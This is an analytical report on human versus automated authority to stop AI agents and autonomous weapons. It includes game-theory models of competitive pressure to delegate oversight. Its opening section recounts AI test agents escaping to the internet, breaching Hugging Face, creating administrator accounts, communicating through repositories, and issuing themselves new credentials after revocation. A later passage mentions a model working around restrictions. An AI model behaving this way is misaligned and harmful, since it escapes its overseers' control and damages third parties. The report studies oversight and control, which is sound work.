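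OpenAI staff had seen warning signs earlier. According to the company's August technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using such a message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the security test, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server that supplied them with software packages. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

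The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A team that reviewed its alarms once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face itself detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI then asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company, and staff began shutting the tests down, not yet knowing that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. They found this out on 20 July, when they asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. This was nine days after the intrusion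 began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Stopping the agents took several steps. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down every workload that used the research model's family, but it found another copy running and shut that down on 29 July.

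Withdrawing agents' access had proved especially unreliable. On 19 July, agents using a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. An operator can revoke a credential in seconds, but an agent that can make another will still have access.

The incident is a strong argument for faster correction but a weaker one for giving an AI coordinator the power to stop agents. The alarm on 27 June worked, and people decided to let the run continue. A coordinator with the power to halt the run on such an alarm might have ended it that day, though this would have interrupted the test. OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests, so the claim is based on a reconstruction. A coordinator running on the same infrastructure might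 also have become a target, since the agents took control of much of it.

OpenAI kept the decision to stop with people but changed what happens when they are unsure. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors page staff about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the default was to let the run continue unless the people on call had a reason to stop it.

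In thirty minutes, an agent that acts every 5 seconds, like those in the fleet of 1,200, would still take 360 actions. The monitors add about 20% to the computing used by the work they check, which is expensive but far below the doubling that Shavit and colleagues feared.

Other companies besides OpenAI have also had agents escape. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

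### How quickly can other companies cut off an agent?

The available figures come from surveys, mostly by companies that sell security software. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of security chiefs, 26% of companies could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% could not identify or stop one at all. Half of the companies that Okta classes as advanced could revoke access within minutes, while 18% of those it classes as reactive could not identify or stop a rogue agent at all.

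SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* covers another survey, in which 32% of enterprises could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes. In the same survey, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope.

Okta sells software for managing identities and access, so it gains if customers find these numbers worrying. Gravitee (2026) released its own agent security survey in an announcement that also promoted its agent-management platform. The answers are also self-reported, and security chiefs estimated how fast their companies would react instead of timing a drill. OpenAI could revoke credentials on the day it decided to, but it took more than a week to discover whose agents were attacking Hugging Face, so a survey only about revocation would have missed most of the delay.

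With those reservations, both surveys found that only about a quarter to a third of companies can respond within minutes. At most of the others, a misbehaving agent probably carries on for hours if only people can correct it.

### Decisions that companies leave to people

Anthropic still advises auto mode users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its documentation warns against using the mode in place of review on sensitive operations. The company can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, in which case new sessions start with manual approval.

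Some of its keenest customers set similar limits. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. At Nuro, Zhou goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Kunsman weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, which is close to the condition for delegation in the previous section. The other two exceptions protect relationships with colleagues, and the condition accounts for harm to those relationships only if the operator assigns it a value.

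People also continued to make the largest decisions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's managers paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models they intended to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many tests of its next model, Astra, were delayed until safer environments were ready. The company said the cost and delay to its research were great.

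These pauses are good evidence that managers will stop valuable work when the danger is plain. They are weaker evidence that people will keep making routine corrections, because a company can reserve the major decisions for its managers while software makes thousands of smaller ones every hour. OpenAI also does not plan to rely mainly on people for its defences. In the same announcement, it said it expected AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

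## Why would a military let software decide when to call off an attack?

Debates about autonomous weapons mostly concern who may start an attack. But an attack may also need to be called off or redirected once the weapon is on its way, because the target may move, a bus may drive into view, or headquarters may learn that the targeted soldiers are its own. Calling off an attack is the military equivalent of stopping an AI agent. Redirecting the weapon is closer to overriding an agent's decision, and is more dangerous because sending a weapon to a new target amounts to starting a second attack.

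Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to strike a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones could give up, ask the brigade what to do, or search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. Giving up would waste the attack, but if the drones search, they may fire on vehicles that no person chose. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the drones then broke the laws of war. An armed force could therefore let software abort an attack without also letting it pick a replacement target.

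### Speed, numbers and jamming

Some attacks are too quick for a person to call off. Suppose an air defence crew launches an interceptor at an aircraft 15 kilometres away, and the interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second (illustrative figures). The crew has 15 seconds to realise that the aircraft is friendly and order the missile to destroy itself, so if they need 20 seconds, they will be too late even though they have the authority to abort.

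Large swarms create the same staffing problem as the fleet of 1,200 agents, but in a much shorter time. If 100 drones attack within two minutes and a supervisor needs 10 seconds to check each target, one supervisor can check 12 targets, so checking all 100 would take at least nine people. One person could still call off the whole swarm with a single command, but might give up 99 sound attacks to prevent one mistake. A coordinator that watches every drone at once could stop the one that is going wrong and let the others continue.

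Hiring more people would help with large swarms, and faster people would help with both problems. Neither helps against jamming, in which the enemy transmits noise on the frequencies that connect a weapon to its operator. Even if the supervisor spots the mistake at once and costs nothing to employ, the abort order doesn't reach the weapon. In simple terms:

chance that a person stops a mistaken attack = chance that the link works × chance that the person spots the mistake in time

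If the link works 30% of the time, a supervisor who reacts instantly and never errs still stops only 30% of mistaken attacks. Suppose the force launches 1,000 attacks and 20 then turn out to be mistaken. The supervisor stops six, and the other 14 go ahead. If software aboard each weapon decides whenever the link is down, and recognises half of the mistakes, it stops another seven. But if it also calls off a tenth of the sound attacks it handles, the force loses about 69 of them. Whether the software is worth using depends on what the lost attacks would have achieved and who would have died in the seven mistaken ones.

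Every weapon that can lose contact with its operators needs a rule for what to do when that happens. During the Cold War, US nuclear bombers on alert would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received an order to continue, so a broken radio link would have called off the attack. If drones followed this rule, an enemy could turn back every attack by jamming. A drone that always carried on would avoid this problem, but nobody could recall it once contact was lost. Letting onboard software decide case by case avoids both problems, so armed forces have a reason to delegate the decision however good their human supervisors are.

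Another option is to protect the link. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and both sides jam each other's drones heavily. Some manufacturers responded with software that guides a drone over the last stretch after it loses contact. Others connected the drone to its pilot by a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot can call off the attack up to the last moment. But the cable can snap or tangle, it limits the drone's range, and a hundred drones trailing cables would be hard to manage.

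Onboard software also has less information than a person at headquarters, because it relies mainly on the weapon's own sensors. If the program that picked the target mistook a bus for a troop carrier, an abort check that uses the same camera and AI model will probably repeat the mistake.

### Aegis, Patriot and the human veto

For decades, air defence crews have used weapons that can fire automatically. Aegis, which runs air and missile defence on many US warships, has several levels of automation. In most of them, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a person has to act before the ship fires a missile. In the most automated, Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that meets conditions the captain has approved in advance, unless the crew stops it. The US Army's ground-based Patriot system has a similar mode. These modes give people only a veto because a large salvo of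 missiles could arrive faster than a crew could approve each shot.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and received no friendly identification signal from it. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Britain's board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were very broad, and that training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

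About ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that it had mistaken for a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the battery's system was set to fire automatically, but its launchers were on standby. When the crew made the launchers ready on orders from headquarters, the system fired. Only the standby setting had kept it from firing, so the crew gave up their veto without intending to attack anything.

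The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system was largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even a low rate of false alarms was dangerous. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

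These findings are more about the decision to fire than about stopping a missile in flight, but they show how weak a human veto can be. The people who shot down the Tornado formally made the decision themselves. But they had a minute to decide, little independent information, and training that favoured trusting the system, so they fired, as an automatic mode would have.

People can also make things worse by overruling accurate data. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending toward them, but the ship's data showed it climbing.

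The captain still decides when to turn on Auto-Special, and can turn it off when the threat has passed or many friendly aircraft are nearby. This is also correction authority, and it doesn't depend on the crew's reflexes because the captain can use it before the decision is urgent.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under this directive, a weapon should complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from its operator before continuing. In Tan's example, if the commander meant the drones to strike only the original formation and jamming cut them off from their operator, they would have to end the attack.

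So US policy already expects software to call off some attacks without a person, but not to continue an attack beyond its set limits without one. Scharre (2023) points out that the directive's original version limited only an attack's duration, while the new one adds its area and allows for other limits. He also notes that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons met such standards, but now only has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

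The directive allows some autonomous weapons to operate without a person who can abort their attacks. It defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operator can intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Three senior officials must approve autonomous weapons that lack such an operator before development and again before the armed forces field them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

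Supervised weapons don't need the review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment. This exemption gives developers of defensive weapons a bureaucratic reason to keep a human veto, apart from any safety benefit.

The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off in all the weapons it covers. This is less than requiring that operators be able to recall a weapon, since switching off a launcher doesn't bring back a missile it has already fired.

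It also incorporates the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI. The "governable" principle requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but doesn't specify whether a person or a coordinator must do so. An operator could satisfy it with software that shuts down a faulty drone automatically.

The directive lists jamming, decoys and lost communications among the causes of failure, but it also says that reducing the risk of failure doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. A drone that broke off whenever it met jamming would be safe but of little use against an enemy with jammers, so designers still have a reason to give it some judgement of its own.

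The directive excludes cyber weapons and systems that are not weapon systems, so software that assigns and cancels strikes for a whole fleet may not be subject to the rules that apply to each drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

### An overdue update

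On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. As of early December, no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

The order itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Like the governable principle, this definition doesn't require a person to take that action. But the memorandum also calls for the new directive to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals. An update could satisfy both definitions by letting coordinators abort attacks while commanders keep the power to overrule them.

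The memorandum also weakens one outside check by calling for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Shavit and colleagues wanted several parties, including companies, to be able to turn an agent off. The Pentagon has reason to object, since a supplier that switched off a system during a battle might endanger the troops who depend on it. But if the military misuses the system or loses control of it, one fewer party can turn it off.

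This follows a contract dispute with Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the company rejected changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took coercive action against it in February and March 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a new policy that would require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

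Written rules also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. A supervisor can't call off an attack that nobody is watching. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey doesn't show how many deployed weapons lack monitoring. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised jobs by February.

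### From starting attacks to monitoring them

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine goes further than its directive. In a June 2026 report carried by NDTV, Bloomberg News described a revised version that the military approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, and it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

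If AI starts an attack and a person only monitors it, the person's main remaining power is to call it off. If software took over that power too, the person could only watch, unless the commander could still overrule the software. The doctrine gives speed and competition as reasons for full autonomy, and both are relevant to stopping an attack as well as starting one.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement is about the present and the doctrine is mostly about the future, so they don't necessarily conflict. But the word "critical" would allow the Pentagon to automate decisions it considers less important. The claim about selecting targets is also hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the official did not count older,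 rule-based software as AI. And a person who approves a strike is in the loop even if jamming later prevents them from stopping it.

The doctrine itself warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation doesn't replace human thinking. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

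AI could also help prevent mistaken attacks. Some targeting experts hope that software could check a planned target against public map services and flag anomalies for a person to review. An anomaly found after launch could give a coordinator a reason to abort. This would be especially useful if the check used information that the weapon's sensors lacked.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a command dedicated to autonomous and robotic weapons on 30 September 2026, but it isn't yet in operation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create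 the command under existing law, but some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems in large numbers. The mission statement that Vincent quotes doesn't mention who may abort an attack, but buying many more drones makes that question harder, because each supervisor will have more of them to watch if the armed forces don't train supervisors as quickly. The plan makes some provision for staff, since it requires the services to create career fields for robotics. The Army also wants to speed up fielding of "autonomous fires" and other systems by fiscal year 2028.

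Hegseth justified the command partly by saying that the pace of war was changing faster than "the process to support it". That is an argument for faster purchasing and organisation, not evidence that people are too slow to call off an attack, though someone could easily use the same phrase to make either argument.

### What China and Britain have said

China has addressed the power to stop more directly than most countries. In a 2022 paper for UN weapons talks, it listed the features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that nobody could terminate it once it had started and that no human intervened or had control at any point in the task. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all the listed features to be unacceptable, so one with a stop command that could rarely be used might fall outside the definition. The paper states a diplomatic position and doesn't describe how Chinese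 units divide abort authority in practice.

Britain's 2022 policy paper on defence AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. This may mean that people supervise the weapon in real time or that they set its limits in advance. A British drone that loses contact could therefore comply with the policy even if no one could call it back, as long as people had set suitable limits before launch.

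### Why commanders want to keep the final say

The risk of friendly fire gives commanders a strong reason to keep control. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies as it rushed to rewrite the directive. Headquarters may know that a patrol has moved or that an allied aircraft has a broken identification transmitter. A weapon can't act on this information without receiving it, and a weapon that receives it but may still reject a stop order is worse.

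Escalation raises similar problems. Suppose two governments agree to a ceasefire while a swarm is in the air. The targets will look as legitimate on the drones' cameras as they did at launch, and only somebody outside the swarm can know that the attack now threatens the ceasefire. Abort software could call off the attack if it received word of the ceasefire, but if jamming blocked the message, it would continue the mission. Software that could redirect the drones might do more harm by choosing a target that the two governments had never fought over.

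Commanders also have reasons to distrust software that stops too easily. Troops may be relying on the strike, and a coordinator that wrongly halts it can get them killed. An enemy who learns what makes the drones break off will also exploit it. If the drones break off whenever they see a bus, the enemy will move its soldiers in buses.

Under the revised targeting doctrine, commanders remain legally responsible for the timing and effects of attacks and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. They therefore have good reason to want the power to end an attack. They might still let software abort attacks as well, since an automatic check may catch a mistake that would otherwise lead to an investigation. But their responsibility gives them a strong reason to reject software that can ignore a recall or choose a new target.

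Jamming can still prevent commanders from calling off an attack, even if they never agreed to give up that power. The practical safeguard is to set limits before launch on how long and where the weapon may operate on its own. If jamming blocks word of a ceasefire, drones limited to 20 minutes and a few square kilometres could keep fighting, but only within that time and area.

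## When does one competitor's handover force the others to follow?

The software company that Shavit and colleagues imagined dropped its checks because it thought a competitor had done so. Whether a real company would have to follow depends on how much it would save by delegating, how much business delegating would win from rivals that keep people in charge, and how much of the resulting harm the company itself would pay for. A simple game between two firms, devised for this report with invented numbers, shows how these factors combine.

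### Two firms and one decision

Each firm either keeps human-only correction or delegates correction to a coordinator. Delegating is worth *c* to the firm, roughly what a single operator saves in wages and gains from speed after paying for the coordinator. If only one firm delegates, it also takes business worth *b* from the other. Delegating causes extra expected harm *d*, for example when the coordinator misses faulty agents that people would have stopped. The firm bears a share *s* of that harm through its own losses, compensation it pays and damage to its reputation, and outsiders bear the rest.

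If both firms keep people in charge, each gets 0. If both delegate, neither takes business from the other, so each gets *c* − *sd*. If only one delegates, it gets *c* + *b* − *sd* and its rival gets −*b*.

Suppose the rival keeps people in charge. Delegating then pays *c* + *b* − *sd* instead of 0. Now suppose the rival has delegated. Delegating pays *c* − *sd* instead of −*b*, which is again an improvement of *c* + *b* − *sd*. A firm therefore does better by delegating, whatever its rival does, if:

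*c* + *b* > *sd*

If both firms delegate, neither wins business from the other, so *c* must be greater than *sd* for them to be better off than if both had kept people.

Let *c* be 2, *b* be 3 and *d* be 8, all in millions of dollars a year.

| Firm's share of the harm | Lone delegator gets | Its rival gets | Each gets if both delegate | Outsiders' loss if both delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 4 |
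| 0.5 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | −3 | 0.4 | 12.8 |

At a share of 0.75, a firm that delegates gains at most 5 and suffers 6 in harm, so human-only correction survives without any law or agreement. Even if its rival has already delegated, a firm loses less by keeping correction with people (3) than by delegating too (4).

At 0.5, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Both delegate and each loses 2, although each would get 0 if both kept people in the role. They could therefore want an agreement to keep people in the role purely for profit, but it would have to be enforceable, because either firm could gain 1 by breaking it alone.

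When the firms bear a 0.2 share of the harm, both prefer to delegate and have no use for such an agreement. Each gets 0.4 while outsiders lose 12.8, so only liability or regulation would change their choice. Liability that raised their share above 0.625 would restore human-only correction. If it raised their share only to 0.5, they would still delegate but would have a reason to seek an agreement themselves.

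Even full liability may not prevent delegation. If the extra harm *d* is 4 and each firm pays for all of it, a firm that delegates alone still gains 1, but each firm loses 2 when both delegate. Liability for harm doesn't remove the gain from taking the other firm's business, which doesn't benefit the two firms together. With these numbers, liability alone can preserve human-only correction only if the extra harm exceeds 5. If the extra harm is below 2, delegation saves more than the harm it causes, and the case for preventing it has to rest on something other than expected harm.

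### Does the first handover cause the second?

In this game, one firm's handover doesn't force its rival to follow, because delegating improves a firm's position by the same amount whether or not the other has delegated. The rival's move makes the firm poorer but doesn't change its best choice, so two firms that delegate at a share of 0.5 would each have done so even if the other had not.

One handover can cause another if a firm loses more by being left behind than it gains by pulling ahead. A firm that loses customers may also lose its investors or be unable to cover its fixed costs. Suppose the firm left behind loses 5 instead of 3, while the lone delegator still gains 3, and each firm bears 0.75 of the harm it causes. The first firm to delegate still loses 1, so neither wants to begin. But once one has delegated, the other loses 4 if it follows and 5 if it doesn't, so a single reckless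 or mistaken firm can lead both to delegate.

With these numbers, a firm keeps people in charge only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A false rumour that the rival plans to hand control to AI could therefore start the handover.

### More rivals, rare disasters and armed forces

The effect of adding firms depends on how much business a lone delegator can take from its rivals. If it takes a total of 3 from its nine rivals in a ten-firm market, the condition for delegating stays the same. If it can take 3 from each rival, then even in a four-firm market it gains 2 + 9, or 11. That is more than the total harm of 8, so a firm would delegate even if it bore all the harm itself.

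Adding firms also makes it more likely that at least one will misjudge the danger. The true value of *d* is 8, but at a share of 0.75, a firm in the original game delegates if it thinks *d* is below about 6.7. If each firm independently has a 10% chance of underestimating *d* this much, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two firms and 65% with ten.

Whether the harm is steady or comes as a rare disaster matters as much as its average size. An expected harm of 8 a year could be a loss of 8 every year or a 1% chance each year of losing 800. In the second case, a company worth 100 can lose at most 100, so its expected loss is 1 a year, an eighth of the total, even if the law makes it liable for everything. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, similarly warn that companies may give too little weight to disasters that would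 cost more than they could pay.

A company also escapes liability if nobody can show that its agents did the damage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent whose purchase orders affect vendors, rivals and workers who never agreed to its use. It argues that liability can work only with a record linking decisions to actions. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed nine days to find out that the agents were its own, and a victim with poorer logs might never learn whom to sue.

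For armed forces, *b* is a military advantage. Falling behind may mean defeat, so the better fit is the version in which falling behind hurts more than pulling ahead helps. Armed forces suffer the losses from friendly fire themselves, but foreign civilians may have no practical way to hold them accountable for a mistaken strike.

Some of the harm may also fall on the rival. Suppose that two armed forces each bear 0.2 of the harm in the original game, and that when either delegates, the other also loses 1 because the risk of an accidental war rises. Each still gains by delegating, but if both do, each ends up with −0.6 instead of 0.4. They therefore have a reason to agree not to delegate, which two companies with the same savings would not have. The same applies to companies if one firm's accident damages the whole industry's reputation.

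### Races to build AI

Most formal models of competition over AI safety are about building AI systems, not stopping them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and can give up safety for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is one minus the team's safety level.

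When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses the same level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = importance of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

Enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If enmity and the importance of capability are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, halving enmity removes the risk because each team then chooses full safety. More information increases the risk. If two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

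These percentages don't carry over to the operators of agent fleets. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race has one winner and that only the winner's precautions matter. They leave out harm to anyone outside the race, so their model has no equivalent of *s*, and none of their assumptions concerns correction authority. The model applies only if human-only correction is treated as a precaution that slows a team down. In that case, it supports the intuition behind *b* that teams take fewer risks when skipping precautions gives them little advantage.

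Askell and colleagues use a more general game in which two firms either develop AI responsibly or don't. They list five things that encourage cooperation: trust that the other will cooperate, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other, and a larger loss when neither cooperates. Trust makes no difference in the single-decision game above, because each firm gains by delegating even if it is certain its rival will not.

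That changes if the firms choose again every year and can see each other's choices. At a share of 0.5, a firm that delegates while its rival keeps people in charge gains 1 that year. If the rival responds by delegating for good, the first firm loses 2 in every later year. Both firms would keep people in charge as long as each year mattered to them more than a third as much as the year before. But this depends on each firm noticing what the other does, and a rival can't easily see who may halt a firm's agents, because that is an internal setting.

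Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, but acknowledge that latecomers often do better. A firm that delays delegation can learn from its rivals' accidents, so *b* may be smaller than it looks. They also assume that companies care only about profit, as a worst case rather than a realistic description. Their idea of responsible development covers testing, delaying and abandoning systems, but not the power to stop an agent that is already running.

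They explain that drug companies don't race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In the two-firm game, this means a higher *s*.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares how people and language models play such races in an experiment. In each round, a company chooses between a safe move worth 1 unit of progress and an unsafe one worth 1.5, but unsafe moves add to the risk that it loses everything at the end. People varied more than the language models, which followed more extreme policies. Variety among decision-makers can slow a handover or start one, since some will hold out and others will move first. But each company in the experiment bears its own risk, so the results don't cover the case in which outsiders suffer most.

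### When nobody has to choose

Firms may also lose human control without working out whether that benefits them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI agents will meet the three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He expects that people will check agents' work carefully at first, but that after months or years without needing to correct anything, companies will remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency".

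Hendrycks addresses the power to stop and override AI agents more directly than the race models do. He imagines two AI systems, one that is easy to deactivate and another so built into daily operations that turning it off would cause serious disruption. The second is more likely to stay in use. An operator could therefore keep the formal right to stop its agents but find, after a few years, that doing so would be too disruptive.

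The two-firm game suggests that selection can favour delegation even when it leaves the delegating firm worse off. At a share of 0.75, the lone delegator loses 1 but its rival loses 3. If investors back whichever firm did better, they will back the delegator. This pressure weakens as the number of firms grows. With five firms, each of the four rivals loses only 0.75, which is less than the delegator loses.

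The rarity of disasters adds to the problem. A firm with a 1% annual chance of catastrophe has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. During that time it looks more efficient than its cautious competitors, and it may drive them out of the market before anyone learns the true risk.

Operators can choose agents for obedience as well as profit, and they have reason to, since an agent that can't be stopped is dangerous to its owner. OpenAI, for example, paused internal access to a model that kept working around its restrictions. Hendrycks argues that competition may override such choices, though he allows that unprecedented coordination could prevent this. His argument is weakest where operators would suffer the damage themselves and can tell in advance which agents resist being stopped.

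*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't require agents to resist anything. It assumes that AI will become more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision-making. It argues that economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they needed human workers and taxpayers, and that they could stop doing so once they no longer need them. Most of the argument is about wages, culture and the state, but it bears on correction authority because the paper predicts that companies with strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive.

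They propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more value companies lose by obeying such a law, the more they will want to delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". Countries that keep people in charge may also lose ground economically to those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their profits to influence the law, so *s* may change. Two firms stuck at a share of 0.5 can agree to keep people in charge, which leaves each with 0, or lobby to reduce their liability until their share is 0.2, which leaves each with 0.4. Before the cost of lobbying, the firms do slightly better with weaker liability, but outsiders lose 12.8 instead of nothing.

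Jedlička (2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out conflict and people's ability to organise against a technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology that opens a door, with people deciding whether to go through it. A serious accident could lead customers, workers or legislators to make delegation much less attractive. As a small example, OpenAI tightened its rules on pausing after the attack on Hugging Face.

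Jedlička's objection is a good reason not to treat the handover as inevitable, but he doesn't show that opposition would come in time. Opposition can also be hard to act on. If companies have already dismissed the people who knew how to supervise their agents, then under a higher *s* they will be punished for accidents but won't immediately have anyone to prevent the next one.

### Can companies keep both control and speed?

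*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many co-authors, published in *Science* in May 2024, warns that companies, governments and militaries might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or be outcompeted. The journalist Timothy Lee quotes the paper in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, but he thinks the dilemma is exaggerated. He argues that organisations can keep people in charge and still get most of what agents offer.

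Lee found Claude Code's step-by-step approval requests annoying and hard to understand, and began giving it blanket permission for common commands. He proposes replacing these requests with a separate sandbox for each agent, containing copies of only the files it needs. If the result is bad, the user deletes the copies and tries again. People review the finished work before it takes effect, and a software company can first release it to 1% of users.

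He also argues that many organisations have little use for extra speed. Banks and hospitals could already work faster with fewer checks, but a serious mistake would hurt them more than the extra speed would help. A company might get a blueprint for a factory in five minutes and still take a year to build it, so a week of review hardly matters. The review may also improve the factory, because managers and contractors know things that the agent was never told.

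In terms of the two-firm game, Lee is claiming that *c* + *b* is small. If sandboxes and efficient review reduce it from 5 to 1, human-only correction survives at any share above 0.125, including 0.2, where both firms previously delegated. His claim is most convincing for hospitals, banks and aircraft makers, where *s* and *d* are also likely to be high.

But a sandbox makes delegation safer too. If it also reduces *d* from 8 to 0.8, a firm that pays for all the harm still gains by delegating. OpenAI follows this logic when it lets Codex work unreviewed inside its sandbox. So Lee's methods may keep the damage small without keeping people as the correctors. That could still be a good outcome, but it doesn't refute the prediction that operators will delegate.

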